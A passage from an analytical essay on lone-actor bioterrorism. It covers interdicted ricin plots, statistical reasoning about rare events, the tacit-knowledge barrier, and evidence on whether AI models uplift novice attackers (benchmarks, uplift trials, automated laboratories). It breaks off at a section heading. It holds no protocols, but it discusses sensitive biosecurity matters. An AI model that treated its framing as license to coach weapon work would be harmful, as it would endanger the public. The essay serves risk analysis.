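In the best-known recent interdiction, German police raided a flat in Cologne in June 2018 and arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian man who had produced a toxin there. He and his German wife, Yasmin H., sympathised with the Islamic State. Prosecutors said the couple wanted to kill and wound as many people as possible in a crowd, according to Arab News' *Tunisian handed 10 years for ricin bomb plot in Germany* (2020). The judge said they had wanted to create "a climate of fear and uncertainty" among Germans. Such intimidation is one of the aims that biological weapons are supposed to serve badly. The couple had also looked into explosives before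 choosing the toxin, so knowing of a simpler weapon did not deter them.

DW's *Man charged with making biological weapon in Cologne* (2018) reports that, according to prosecutors, the authorities first became suspicious in mid-May because of the man's online purchases. German media later reported that the CIA had noticed the purchases and passed on a tip. The raid came quickly, about a month after the order, but he had already made some of the toxin.

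In March 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison. He admitted building a device but denied planning to use it in Germany. His lawyers conceded his guilt and asked for eight years. The court tried his wife separately and gave her eight years for helping him, as Business Recorder reported.

Holger Münch, the head of Germany's federal criminal police, said the arrests had probably prevented the country's first biological attack. The case is imperfect evidence about lone actors, though, because besides his wife, the man allegedly had an adviser abroad with links to the Islamic State, according to CTC Sentinel's *From the Editor*. That contact may have made him more capable, but it also gave intelligence agencies another way to detect him.

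### Stopped from doing what?

A stopped plot proves that somebody tried, not that the plot would have worked, and the people who announce arrests have little reason to dwell on the difference. The Düsseldorf judge said the couple had made enough toxin to kill up to 13,500 people, but that figure is based on the quantity of toxin and is at best a theoretical maximum. Nobody used the Cologne toxin, so there is no actual toll to compare with the judge's figure, but the toxin letters to American presidents injured nobody.

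In a later case, in January 2023, police in Castrop-Rauxel, Germany, arrested a man after his online conversations with people close to the Islamic State alerted investigators. He had received instructions for making toxic substances and had begun gathering the materials. The judge who convicted him said that "the instructions were unusable", IranWire reported. The police were right to arrest him, but the arrest can't be counted as having saved the lives of his intended victims.

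Policing therefore explains less of the gap than the number of stopped plots suggests. If most of those plots would have failed anyway, then without the police there would have been more failures, a few small attacks, and some number of serious ones that nobody can estimate. The people most likely to have succeeded were skilled insiders, and the police did not stop the most important of them, the sender of the 2001 letters, before the attacks.

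### Not wanting to, or not thinking it would work

The claim about choice has a different weakness. Researchers have to infer intent from what people do, which also depends on what people think they can achieve. A low number of biological plots could mean that almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic, or that those who do have heard how hard it is and don't try.

Ackerman and Jacome (NDU Press, 2018) warned against reading too much into the lack of successful attacks. They counted more than 517 cases since 1990 in which violent groups or individuals had pursued or tried to use unconventional weapons, many apparently intended to cause harm on a very large scale. Only 107 of the cases involved biological weapons, but the wish to cause mass harm was not quite as rare as one might infer from the casualty figures.

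There is also evidence that interest in biological weapons depends on how difficult they seem. Al-Zawahiri's memo and Asahara's suspicion of an American trick both suggest that talk of easy weapons helped attract both men.

The restraint of trained biologists is the best evidence on the other side, because ignorance or an exaggerated idea of the difficulty can hardly explain it. But biologists may be less likely to want to kill than people who would like to have their abilities. Education doesn't guarantee restraint either. START's data give the schooling of only 148 of the 541 perpetrators, but 54 of the 148 had at least some postgraduate education, and medicine was the most common field.

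The past 25 years cast doubt on the idea that talk of easy weapons is enough to produce plots. Politicians, scientists and newspapers spent much of that time saying that biological attacks were becoming easy. Yet according to Binder, ideological incidents with unconventional weapons have generally declined since about 2000, apart from surges mostly tied to particular groups and wars. Perhaps would-be attackers looked into it and found that such attacks were harder than the newspapers claimed. If so, the difficulty will deter people only as long as they still find it when they investigate.

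### If it starts to look easier

The rate of attempts therefore depends on how many people want to cause mass harm and on how attractive biology looks to them compared with the alternatives, so the past rate need not hold. Suppose a thousand people in some period want to commit mass murder and 1 percent of them choose biology. If biology comes to look more promising and the share rises to 5 percent, the number of attempts goes from ten to fifty, even though no more people want to commit mass murder.

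The first change may be in what would-be attackers believe they can do. They act on that belief, and confident-sounding advice could persuade them to start something they can't finish. The early signs would then be more arrests, abandoned projects and amateurs with unusable instructions, without an increase in deaths. START's data run to June 2024, about a year and a half after AI chatbots came into wide use, and show no such rise. The last year with more than ten incidents of any kind was 2017. However, cases often become public only after a delay, so the most recent years may have had more incidents than the data show.

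## The view that the warnings were early, not wrong

A third explanation is that the forecasters saw where biology was heading but misjudged how long it would take. Someone who predicted in 1995 that people would soon watch most of their films over the internet would have been right, but more than a decade too early. The forecasters' defenders think that both the number of people who attempt bioterrorism and their chances of succeeding are rising.

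Anyone whose prediction has failed can claim it was early, not wrong. This defence has merit only if there is good reason to expect the event and some way to find out that it isn't coming.

### The case for the forecasters

Biotechnology has kept getting cheaper and requiring less training since Joy wrote. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, writing in CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022), compares it with computing, which moved from room-sized machines in a few institutions to personal laptops. In 2022, she found a beginner's gene-engineering kit for $169 and a home laboratory kit for less than $2,000. Only a handful of states used to have biological weapons programmes, and no more than eight programmes ran at once between 1915 and 2015. Companies, universities and hobbyists now drive the science, so Cronin thinks databases of past incidents are a poor guide to what comes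 next.

She writes, though, that amateurs lack the tacit knowledge to pose a serious threat, and that the threat from terrorist groups using familiar agents has declined. She worries more about knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives, groups with secret state backing, and people who experiment irresponsibly. Her forecast is more modest than Joy's because it doesn't assume that knowledge alone is enough, since an insider already has the skill.

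One of her examples is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of twin girls before their birth in 2018. Three years earlier, an experiment on an embryo had provoked an outcry and calls never to make a baby this way. A court sent him to prison for three years. The case shows that a strong consensus among scientists will not restrain every scientist, but it isn't evidence about biologists who want to kill, because he wasn't trying to hurt anybody.

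Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum, had made a similar argument about insiders in *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (2009). He accepted that most terrorists would stay with explosives, because they avoid risk and copy what has worked for others. The groups he knew to have had biological programmes (al-Qaeda, Aum and the Rajneeshees) had money, patience and somewhere to work undisturbed. But he didn't expect this to last, and he gave the Unabomber as his reason. Ted Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics, attacked 16 times over 18 years before his capture, and his bombs steadily improved. Danzig wrote that if the next such person has a doctorate in biology, we should expect pathogens instead of pipe bombs.

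Kaczynski's case shows that a solitary attacker can have the patience for a long project, but it gives less support to the idea that a biologist would choose a biological weapon. His doctorate had nothing to do with explosives, and he chose them anyway, so a misanthropic biologist might also choose a weapon unrelated to his training. Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters, fits Danzig's prediction better.

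Danzig also expected a successful attack to inspire imitators. Hijacking aircraft and kidnapping diplomats had little precedent until somebody succeeded dramatically, and then many people did it. He thought bioterrorism might follow the same pattern, with a long quiet period before a sudden rise in attacks. If so, the quiet quarter-century is part of that early period. The anthrax letters are a difficult case for this idea. They were a dramatic attack that killed five people, yet most of the people who copied them sent harmless powder. Danzig could reply that he meant an attacker who strikes repeatedly and effectively, and that technical difficulty would slow imitators.

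In *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"*, the ethicist Søren Holm (2017) argues that a big attack would instead make further attacks less likely, because governments would respond with extensive regulation and surveillance. Both effects occurred with hijacking, which spread quickly and then declined once airports began to search passengers.

The last argument concerns how large a disaster could be. Rees compares biological risk with financial markets, where one crash can wipe out many years of gradual gains. The long decline in violence that Pinker documented may be real and still encourage too much confidence, particularly if the worst possible disaster keeps growing as the world becomes more connected. Rees and Pinker describe the real nightmare as "a deranged loner with biotech expertise" who thinks there are too many people and doesn't care who falls ill.

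If the danger lies in rare extremes, one might still expect some smaller attacks as well. Suppose attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. For every attack that killed at least a million people, there would then be about a thousand that killed at least a thousand. The deadliest biological attack by an individual in the past quarter-century killed five. Holm makes a related point about the most extreme forecasts, in which a tenth of humanity dies. An attack that killed a million people would be by far the deadliest terrorist attack in history, but these forecasts involve hundreds of times as many deaths. Forecasters therefore have to assume that an attack on that scale would come before a smaller one had provoked a crackdown, which Holm calls possible but not very likely. Contagious diseases weaken this argument somewhat, because an outbreak that doesn't die out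 after a few cases can spread to millions without stopping in between.

### Did the warnings help?

The forecasters' defenders can also say that the warnings worked. The United States spent heavily on biodefence after 2001, and perhaps that spending prevented the predicted attacks.

Much of the money went on vaccines, drugs and plans for treating the sick, which only help after someone has released a biological agent. No lone actor has carried out an attack large enough to need them, so they can't have turned a catastrophe into a minor incident, though they might have discouraged people from trying. The Graham-Talent commission's report card, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), says that deterring bioterrorism depends on the country's ability to limit an attack's effects. But it also calls virtually every link in the American response weak, from detecting an attack to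 cleaning up after it, so an attacker who read it would have found little to deter him. The 2009 swine flu pandemic peaked before most Americans could get the vaccine, despite months of warning.

Controls on dangerous agents and police work are more plausible explanations for the lack of attacks, and they probably stopped a few. But lone actors hardly ever caused mass casualties with biological agents before governments tightened the controls, and they haven't done so since in countries that spent far less on defence. Defenders of this view can answer that the underlying danger was rising all along and the controls kept pace with it. That may be true, but they need evidence of the rise other than the absence of attacks.

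Some of the spending on biodefence may have made things worse. If the most likely attacker is a trained insider, building more laboratories increases the number of people with the training to carry out an attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, funding for biodefence research had grown substantially by late 2008, and tens to hundreds of American high-containment laboratories were not required to register with the government. The commission wanted all of them registered and better secured.

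### What a record of zero can show

Doctors face a version of this problem. A surgeon who has done fifty operations without a particular complication can't conclude that the risk is zero, but would like to know how high it could be. In 1983 the Canadian statistician Hanley published a solution, the **rule of three**, in *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons in particular. If something has not happened in n cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. For the surgeon, that is 3/50, or 6 percent.

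The rule comes from asking how high the probability could be before a clean record became a surprise. If the chance of an attack each year is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

No lone actor is known to have killed or injured at least a hundred people in a biological attack in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. This puts an upper limit of about 12 percent (3/25) on the annual probability of such an attack. If the probability had been constant and any higher, the chance of going 25 years without one would have been less than about one in twenty.

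Twelve percent is an upper limit and should not be used as an estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when used in further calculations, such as a budget. They advise also using all other available information, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". Here that would include what is known about skill, motive and policing.

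The threshold also matters a great deal. If it falls from a hundred casualties to twenty, the anthrax letters count, and there has been one attack in the 26 years from 2001 to 2026. Cook (2023), in *First time seeing a rare event*, works out what a first event does to the estimate. The best single guess jumps from zero to 1/n, and the 95 percent range becomes roughly 0.1/n to 4.7/n. That gives about 4 percent a year, with a range from 0.4 to 18 percent. (Starting the count in the year of the attack is a little unfair to the sceptics, and starting it a year later is a little unfair to the forecasters.)

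The same arithmetic can test a particular forecast. Suppose someone had forecast in December 2008 that a lone-actor attack with a hundred casualties was "more likely than not" within five years. If that meant exactly 50 percent, the yearly chance p satisfies (1 − p)⁵ = 0.5, so p is about 13 percent. If that rate had held, the chance of no such attack in the eighteen years since would be about 8 percent.

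| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of 18 years without one |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

The wording is the Graham-Talent commission's, but the example only illustrates the method and does not score the commission, which had any weapon of mass destruction in mind. One of its own members, Henry Sokolski, told the Arms Control Association that the government estimate behind the prediction allowed for a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". That is a far likelier event than the one in the table. (Graham's answer to such criticism was that the anthrax letters had killed only five people but cost billions of dollars.)

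Eighteen years without an attack are about ten times as likely if the annual chance of one is 1 percent as if it is 13 percent. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely should now be about 91 percent confident in the lower one. Anyone who believed the higher figure should now be much less confident in it.

Someone who starts out thinking that an annual chance of attack of 1 percent and one of 0.1 percent are equally likely would, after eighteen years without an attack, be 54 percent confident in the lower figure. It would take about 250 such years to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Yet the two rates amount to roughly one attack a century and one a millennium, and sensible people could want very different policies for each.

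Informed people still disagree by that much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Williams describes, seven specialists in biological risk gave a median chance of about 1 percent that disease would wipe out humanity by 2100. The median among 77 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, was 0.012 percent, over eighty times lower. The question covered natural diseases as well as engineered ones, and extinction is a much larger event than any attack discussed here. The two groups were closer on questions about the use of biological weapons. The lack of an extinction so far doesn't show which group is right.

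### Where the arithmetic misleads

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, points out that the rule of three assumes independent cases and a constant probability. Terrorist attacks are not independent of one another, and their probability is not constant.

Counting the years without an epidemic caused by a lone actor is a poor way to judge how hard it is to cause one, because we learn nothing from years in which nobody tries. Suppose ten lone actors made a serious attempt in the past 25 years and all of them failed. The chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If two hundred tried and failed, the upper limit would be about 1.5 percent. In both cases there would be 25 years without a success, and nobody knows which number of attempts is closer to the truth.

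The tournament's forecasters had the same trouble. They disagreed over whether to count only confirmed uses of biological weapons, or also attempts and suspected uses, or even cases where someone might have used such a weapon if they could have got one. Most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question, which gave them a base rate of zero for most questions on biological weapons. Most teams also expected technology to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen, so few were probably satisfied with a base rate of zero.

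If people's capabilities are growing, the yearly chance of an attack is growing too, and a constant rate is the wrong model. Suppose the chance was 0.1 percent a year at the start and doubled every five years. The probability of getting through the first 25 years without an attack would be 86 percent. A constant rate of 0.6 percent a year gives the same probability, so the record so far fits both equally well. But over the following 25 years, the constant rate implies a 14 percent chance of at least one attack, while the doubling rate makes one all but certain.

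This is the best argument the forecasters' defenders have, and it shows why the quiet years alone aren't very reassuring. But it establishes only that the risk could be rising. The record is just as consistent with the yearly chance of an attack halving every five years because police and regulators are improving faster than amateurs. Falling sequencing prices can't settle which is right.

The last complication is that many of the failed predictions relied on the same assumption, that wider access to knowledge and tools means wider ability to use them. At first this helps the forecasters, because the failures don't all count as separate evidence against them. Holm found that the argument had changed so little that he could write it with a blank for the technology: evil people exist, biology is one way to kill huge numbers of people, and Technology X will make a dangerous pathogen easier and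 cheaper to produce and easier to hide. Writers had filled the blank with genetic engineering in the 1970s and later with synthetic biology and gene editing, often citing the same few experiments as examples.

Five independent forecasts that each had an even chance of coming true would all fail only about 3 percent of the time, but if all five depended on one assumption with an even chance of being right, they would all fail half the time. The forecasts' deadlines also overlap, so the same uneventful years count against several of them. Five such failures are little more evidence against the warnings than one. Agreement among the forecasters was weak evidence for the same reason. An official who heard the warning from a computer scientist, a cosmologist and a panel of biologists may have heard the same argument each time.

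### How the defence could fail

Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting experts' political predictions, and catalogued the excuses they made when those predictions failed. One excuse in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, as the investment research site CXO Advisory summarises it, was being "off on timing". Others were that it had been a close call, or that they had been unlucky. Any of these may be true in a given case, but experts use them much more readily for their own failures than for other people's.

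No number of years without an attack could disprove Danzig's version of this view, because it gives no date. He wrote, correctly, that "complete uncertainty as to timing should not be equated with improbability". But he also wrote that the coming of bioterrorism "seems more likely than not" without saying by when, so an attack in 2090 would still prove him right.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* repeats the argument about a growing pool of capable people. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) replies that this argument shows only that somebody may want a catastrophe, and that Ord also needs to show that cheaper biotechnology will soon let such a person cause one. Ord was defending a very high estimate of the risk to humanity's whole future, one in thirty by 2100, so he had more to prove than someone who fears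 an attack with a hundred casualties. A reader of Thorstad's essay objected that home biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that there can't be evidence of this yet. The objection is sound, but if the danger is going to grow over sixty years, some of the growth ought to be visible after ten or twenty.

The clearest sign that the technical barrier was coming down would be untrained people getting better at real laboratory tasks, in tests that use the same tasks each time. Another would be police uncovering more amateurs who had made something dangerous and fewer with instructions that didn't work. In Carus's twentieth-century cases, nobody without some scientific or medical training made anyone ill, so a run of exceptions would be strong evidence. So would a couple of students completing in a summer the kind of published work that once took an expert team years.

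If prices fall for another decade and none of this happens, the forecasters' defenders should concede that access and ability are less closely connected than they thought. The number of trained biologists will almost certainly keep growing too. If attacks by them stay as rare as they have been since 2001, defenders of the insider version should concede that the number of biologists was not a good reason to worry.

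Some observations would be weaker evidence than people will claim. A second case like the anthrax letters would support Danzig and Cronin, but not Joy's idea that the danger was spreading to everyone else. Another cheap kit or alarming speech wouldn't support either side.

A mass-casualty attack by an untrained person would be much stronger evidence than any single quiet year. If the yearly chance is constant, one attack next year would make a 1 percent chance about eight times as credible, relative to a 0.1 percent chance, as it was at the start of the record. Moving the odds that far in the other direction would take some 230 quiet years. This is a good reason not to wait for an attack before deciding who was right. Williams suggests asking forecasters more short-term questions whose answers bear on the risk, such as how many people graduate with degrees in virology. Questions about what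 beginners can do would be better still, and there is reason to ask them soon because some people now expect AI to lead to such an attack.

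## Whether AI supplies what the internet did not

For about 25 years, anyone with an internet connection has been able to read a great deal of biology, and the attacks that forecasters expected haven't come. Some people expect the same of AI because they see it as a faster way to find the same material. Others think AI can give a kind of help that web pages never could. Who is right depends largely on why the internet made so little difference.

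*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk from someone who already had internet access. It quoted a US national commission on biotechnology, which had judged in January 2024 that models offered no information beyond what was already online. These findings offer little reassurance if would-be attackers never lacked information. In that case, the added risk depends on whether models help with the things those people did lack.

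### A page and a conversation

Suppose a beginner's loaf of bread comes out flat. A cookbook may list six possible reasons, but the list is the same for every reader, so the beginner has to work out which one applies. With an AI model, the beginner can share a photograph of the loaf, answer a question about how warm the kitchen was, and get a suggestion of the most likely cause. They can do the same after the next failure.

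The internet was never entirely static, of course. People ask strangers for help on forums and watch videos of skilled workers, and Revill and Jefferson found that communication technology had partly eroded tacit knowledge years before chatbots existed. AI continues that process, so the disagreement is about how much further it goes. One difference is that a forum user has to wait for an answer and tell strangers what he is doing, which someone planning a crime would rather avoid. A model answers at once, as often as he likes. (It is less private than it may feel, as the accounts that Anthropic banned show.)

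AI should help most with weak tacit knowledge, the unwritten details that a sentence or two can convey. It should help less with physical skill, which takes practice, though its comments on each attempt may shorten that practice, as a good coach's do. Communal knowledge is the hardest to judge. A lone actor can't hire a team of specialists, but he can now consult a model trained in all their fields. The model would replace the specialists to the extent that their value lay in what they could explain rather than in what they could do.

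### RAND's argument and the Norwegian bomber

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that tacit knowledge is not a reliable barrier. They think AI companies' safety assessments underestimate the danger by assuming that it is.

They argue that tacit knowledge is a bundle of separate abilities, though people talk about it as one thing that a person either has or lacks. Someone can describe each ability in words, and language models are good at doing this. Know-how that has been put into words is by definition no longer tacit. They call these abilities "elements of success" and want developers to test whether models can guide a user through them.

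Brent and McKelvey's argument is weakest where it moves from describing an ability to having it. The British physicists who learned the greased-thread trick still needed about a year of practice. Defining tacit knowledge as whatever nobody can articulate makes part of the conclusion true by definition, but it doesn't remove the need for practice. However, the argument requires only that words convey enough for a determined person to manage the rest.

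Their direct evidence comes from conversations with three models from 2024, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology task. No beginner then tried to follow that guidance in a laboratory, so the finding covers only the quality of the advice.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, worked alone, and learned to build a bomb from public sources, mostly online. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay by Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia on their RAND paper, stresses that Breivik had to choose between alternatives, adapt to his circumstances and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems, rather than just follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was more complex than the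 laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

Breivik's case shows that an untrained person can learn a hard technical task alone. But he worked with chemicals, and Danzig's study of Aum found that recipes are easier to follow in chemistry than in biology. He is also only one man, known to us because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. His case also illustrates the appeal of simpler weapons, since his guns killed far more people than the bomb he had worked so hard on.

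Breivik had only the internet. If the internet of 2011 could teach a beginner something harder than virology, then lack of skill can't be what has prevented biological attacks since, and the most likely explanation is lack of motive. An AI model that teaches better than the internet would then change less than the RAND paper suggests. A defender of the paper could reply that Breivik was unusually persistent, and that a model would let much less persistent people get as far as he did. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about how many people could succeed, which one remarkable case can't establish.

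In the June 2025 version of their paper, Brent and McKelvey called for better tests but acknowledged that these might already come too late to do much good.

### Weeks for some skills, years for others

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, made a related argument in October 2026 in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). The paper draws on about 60 years of laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists to estimate how long different skills take to learn.

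| Skill | Time to learn it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common problems | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgment at the bottom of the table is a real barrier, but they object to using "tacit knowledge" for the whole table, because it makes the easy skills seem as difficult as the hard ones. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students take part in iGEM each year. Jia and colleagues add that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

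These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that people can learn it alone, because most students have a teacher who chose an exercise that works and can see what they are doing wrong. The most important claim is that the simplest route to misuse requires only the foundational skills. If that is true, the years at the bottom of the table offer little protection. Nobody can responsibly prove this claim in public, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust. The history of weapons programmes can't settle it either, because those programmes attempted something far more ambitious than the simplest harmful act.

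Modest help at each step of a task can greatly raise the chance of completing it, which is why people can agree about how helpful AI is and still disagree about the result. Suppose a task has ten steps and allows no second attempts. A beginner with an 80 percent chance of getting each step right will complete it about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If good advice raises the chance at each step to 95 percent, he will complete it about 60 percent of the time.

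If instead nine of the steps already have a 95 percent chance of success and the tenth has a 5 percent chance, he will complete the task about 3 percent of the time. Perfect help with the nine easy steps would raise that only to 5 percent. SecureBio's view resembles the first case, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's resembles the second.

### Advice to someone who can't judge it

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley set out her doubts about AI in the Hear This Idea interview, when ChatGPT was still fairly new. She thinks people wrongly imagine that a technology works by itself. A former student of hers studied a common laboratory machine and found that it automated only one step and left people to solve the problems it created. The ready-made kits that biologists buy to save time also need troubleshooting. When a kit fails, scientists share solutions online, but what works for one person often doesn't work for another.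 Unlike an experienced user, a beginner can't tell whether the tool or her own work is at fault.

She made the same point about a team that had asked its drug-design software for toxic molecules and received tens of thousands of suggestions. The team hadn't made any of the molecules, and promising ideas often fail during drug development.

Beginners also lack the knowledge to notice when a model is wrong. She described a nuclear weapons expert who asked ChatGPT about his own career and got a convincing account with invented quotations, including testimony to Congress that he had never given. He could spot the errors because he was the subject. Someone with no background in biology might follow equally convincing but wrong advice for months. She observed that this helps prevent proliferation because it wastes the attacker's resources.

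Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares learning biology to learning plumbing or surgery. An AI model could describe a beginner's likely failures in advance, but on this view the beginner still has to go through them.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversations that beginners had with AI models during a 2025 trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's worry, but models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which suggests that the problem is shrinking. The frequent errors in the trial also undermine the idea that only a lack of tacit knowledge held the beginners back.

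The result is hard to reconcile with the RAND paper, which found that even models from 2024 gave accurate guidance. One likely reason is that the people asking differed in expertise. An expert knows what to ask, includes the details that matter and notices when an answer is wrong, while a beginner may leave out a fact that would have changed the answer.

When an interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley whether she would worry about an automated assistant that could look at a dish and tell whether the cells were healthy, she doubted that a machine could capture that kind of judgment and thought a human would always have to be involved somewhere. By mid-2025, models were outscoring experts on questions about photographs of laboratory problems. Her points about organisation and physical practice don't depend on that prediction. She also complained that people treat each new technology as if it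 raises the danger from zero to 100 percent, when they should ask whether it adds half a percent or ten. Test scores alone don't show how much a model adds to the danger.

### Higher scores than the virologists

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers from SecureBio and other organisations published in April 2025. It asks about practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists.

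In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to that October. On the institute's set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent, and the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than that, or about 61 percent. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, biology experts scored 44 percent and the best models scored a little over 80 percent.

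Two of the institute's other results are more relevant to what the internet couldn't do. In the test with photographs, the questions imitated how a novice would ask for help, and experts scored between 42 and 64 percent on the three tasks. Until shortly before, models had given much worse advice than a doctoral student in the right laboratory could. In the other test, which covered written plans for experiments, models could produce plans from late 2024 that graders judged feasible, and the institute confirmed a selection of them in a real laboratory. But the models still struggled to complete one long design task on a computer. They could find the parts online but failed to put them together correctly.

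The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam among the highest-scoring models of late 2026 on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 21.1 percent. That part excludes the 172 of 279 questions that require images, which are the ones most like a beginner showing someone a failed experiment and asking what went wrong. Outscoring experts is also no longer unusual. The UK AI Security Institute first saw a model outperform experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model it tested could.

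The virologists got nearly four in five questions wrong, yet they can do virology, so their competence at the bench must come largely from something these tests don't measure. A model that gets twice as many right is clearly better at the questions, but it doesn't necessarily have that competence.

Test questions differ from real projects partly because the examiner has already noticed that the experiment went wrong, chosen the relevant details and taken a usable photograph. A beginner may not notice the problem until weeks later. Most questions also stand alone, whereas an early mistake in a real project spoils everything after it. Nor does a question set test whether someone can work with their hands, cope with missing supplies or keep the project secret. The UK AI Security Institute says a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support that doctoral researchers give.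 The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

Some omissions could make models look less useful than they are. In a real conversation, a model can ask for a detail the user forgot, and the user can send a new photograph. The institute thinks its tests may generally underestimate what models can do. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that measuring a model alone can mislead, because what matters is how the person and the model work together.

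### A laboratory run by agents

If AI can't supply physical skill, a robot might. On 4 November 2026, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, an automated laboratory, in *Nature*. Earlier automated laboratories mostly relied on experts to choose the instruments and set the procedure in advance, with AI helping at particular stages. With AutoDNA, a user makes a request in ordinary language. According to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, an article in China Science Daily, a group of AI agents then searches the literature, plans the experiment, writes the code that controls the instruments, runs them, analyses the results and revises the plan.

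In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back accurately, which took 11,382 separate hardware operations. This is evidence that agents can keep a long physical procedure on track, one of the things the paper tests leave out.

Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals, so they avoided the unpredictability that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers biology's special difficulty. The team did not test whether novices could do dangerous work with the system, or measure how much it would help them.

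Other automated laboratories have a similarly mixed record. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that an AI-driven system, in a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, ran more than 36,000 tests in two months and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 percent from an earlier benchmark. But Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper on a laboratory that had supposedly made dozens of new materials by itself within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new, and the journal later published a correction.

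AutoDNA still weakens one form of the skill argument. Turner points out that the system depends on human expertise, but the person requesting an experiment doesn't need to have that expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may be right that a human will always be involved somewhere in the process, but that human could be an engineer who has never met the user.

A lone actor is unlikely to own such a laboratory, and using someone else's would involve its operators, who could examine his request before the machines start. AutoDNA's existing checks simulate the instrument code to catch mistakes, but don't assess whether the experiment should be run at all. Haibo Chen, one of its creators, says the laboratory would need a proper biosecurity plan, with people who authorise experiments and can pause them. If laboratories like this become common, their access rules may matter more than their users' skill.

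### What would settle it

Neither side now denies that models know a great deal, so more high scores on written questions won't settle the dispute. The useful evidence would come from studies of untrained people doing harmless but realistic laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that lack of skill is often the main barrier for these people, and that such studies are difficult to do well.

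To test whether conversation adds much to written instructions, researchers could give one group of beginners a complete and accurate set of instructions, and a second group the same instructions plus a model that answers questions and examines photographs. If both groups did about equally well, the conversation would be adding little, and the history of the internet would be a fair guide to AI, but not if the second group did much better. A third group with an experienced human teacher would show how much of a mentor's benefit the model provided.

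Where people failed would also matter. If those with AI understood every problem but still couldn't carry out the work, the remaining barrier would be physical practice. It would be judgment if their technique was fine but they kept trusting bad results. A study could also test SecureBio's estimates if it lasted long enough for beginners to improve, since an afternoon in a laboratory can't show whether AI turns months of learning into weeks.

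Any answer would apply only to the models studied, as the improvement between 2025 and 2026 shows, so researchers would have to repeat the work. They also can't test the dangerous tasks directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that AI's real-world effect on such weapons remained unclear, partly because of secrecy and prohibitions on testing, and that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical difficulties was confidential. Some doubt will therefore remain about how well harmless tasks stand in for harmful ones, but beginners have now attempted the harmless tasks in several trials, with and without AI.

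## What the uplift trials have found

In an uplift trial, as in a drug trial, researchers assign people to groups at random. One group gets an AI model and the internet, and the other gets only the internet. Both groups do the same task, and the researchers compare the results. In the first trials, participants only wrote plans, which are much cheaper to study than laboratory work.

### Plans on paper

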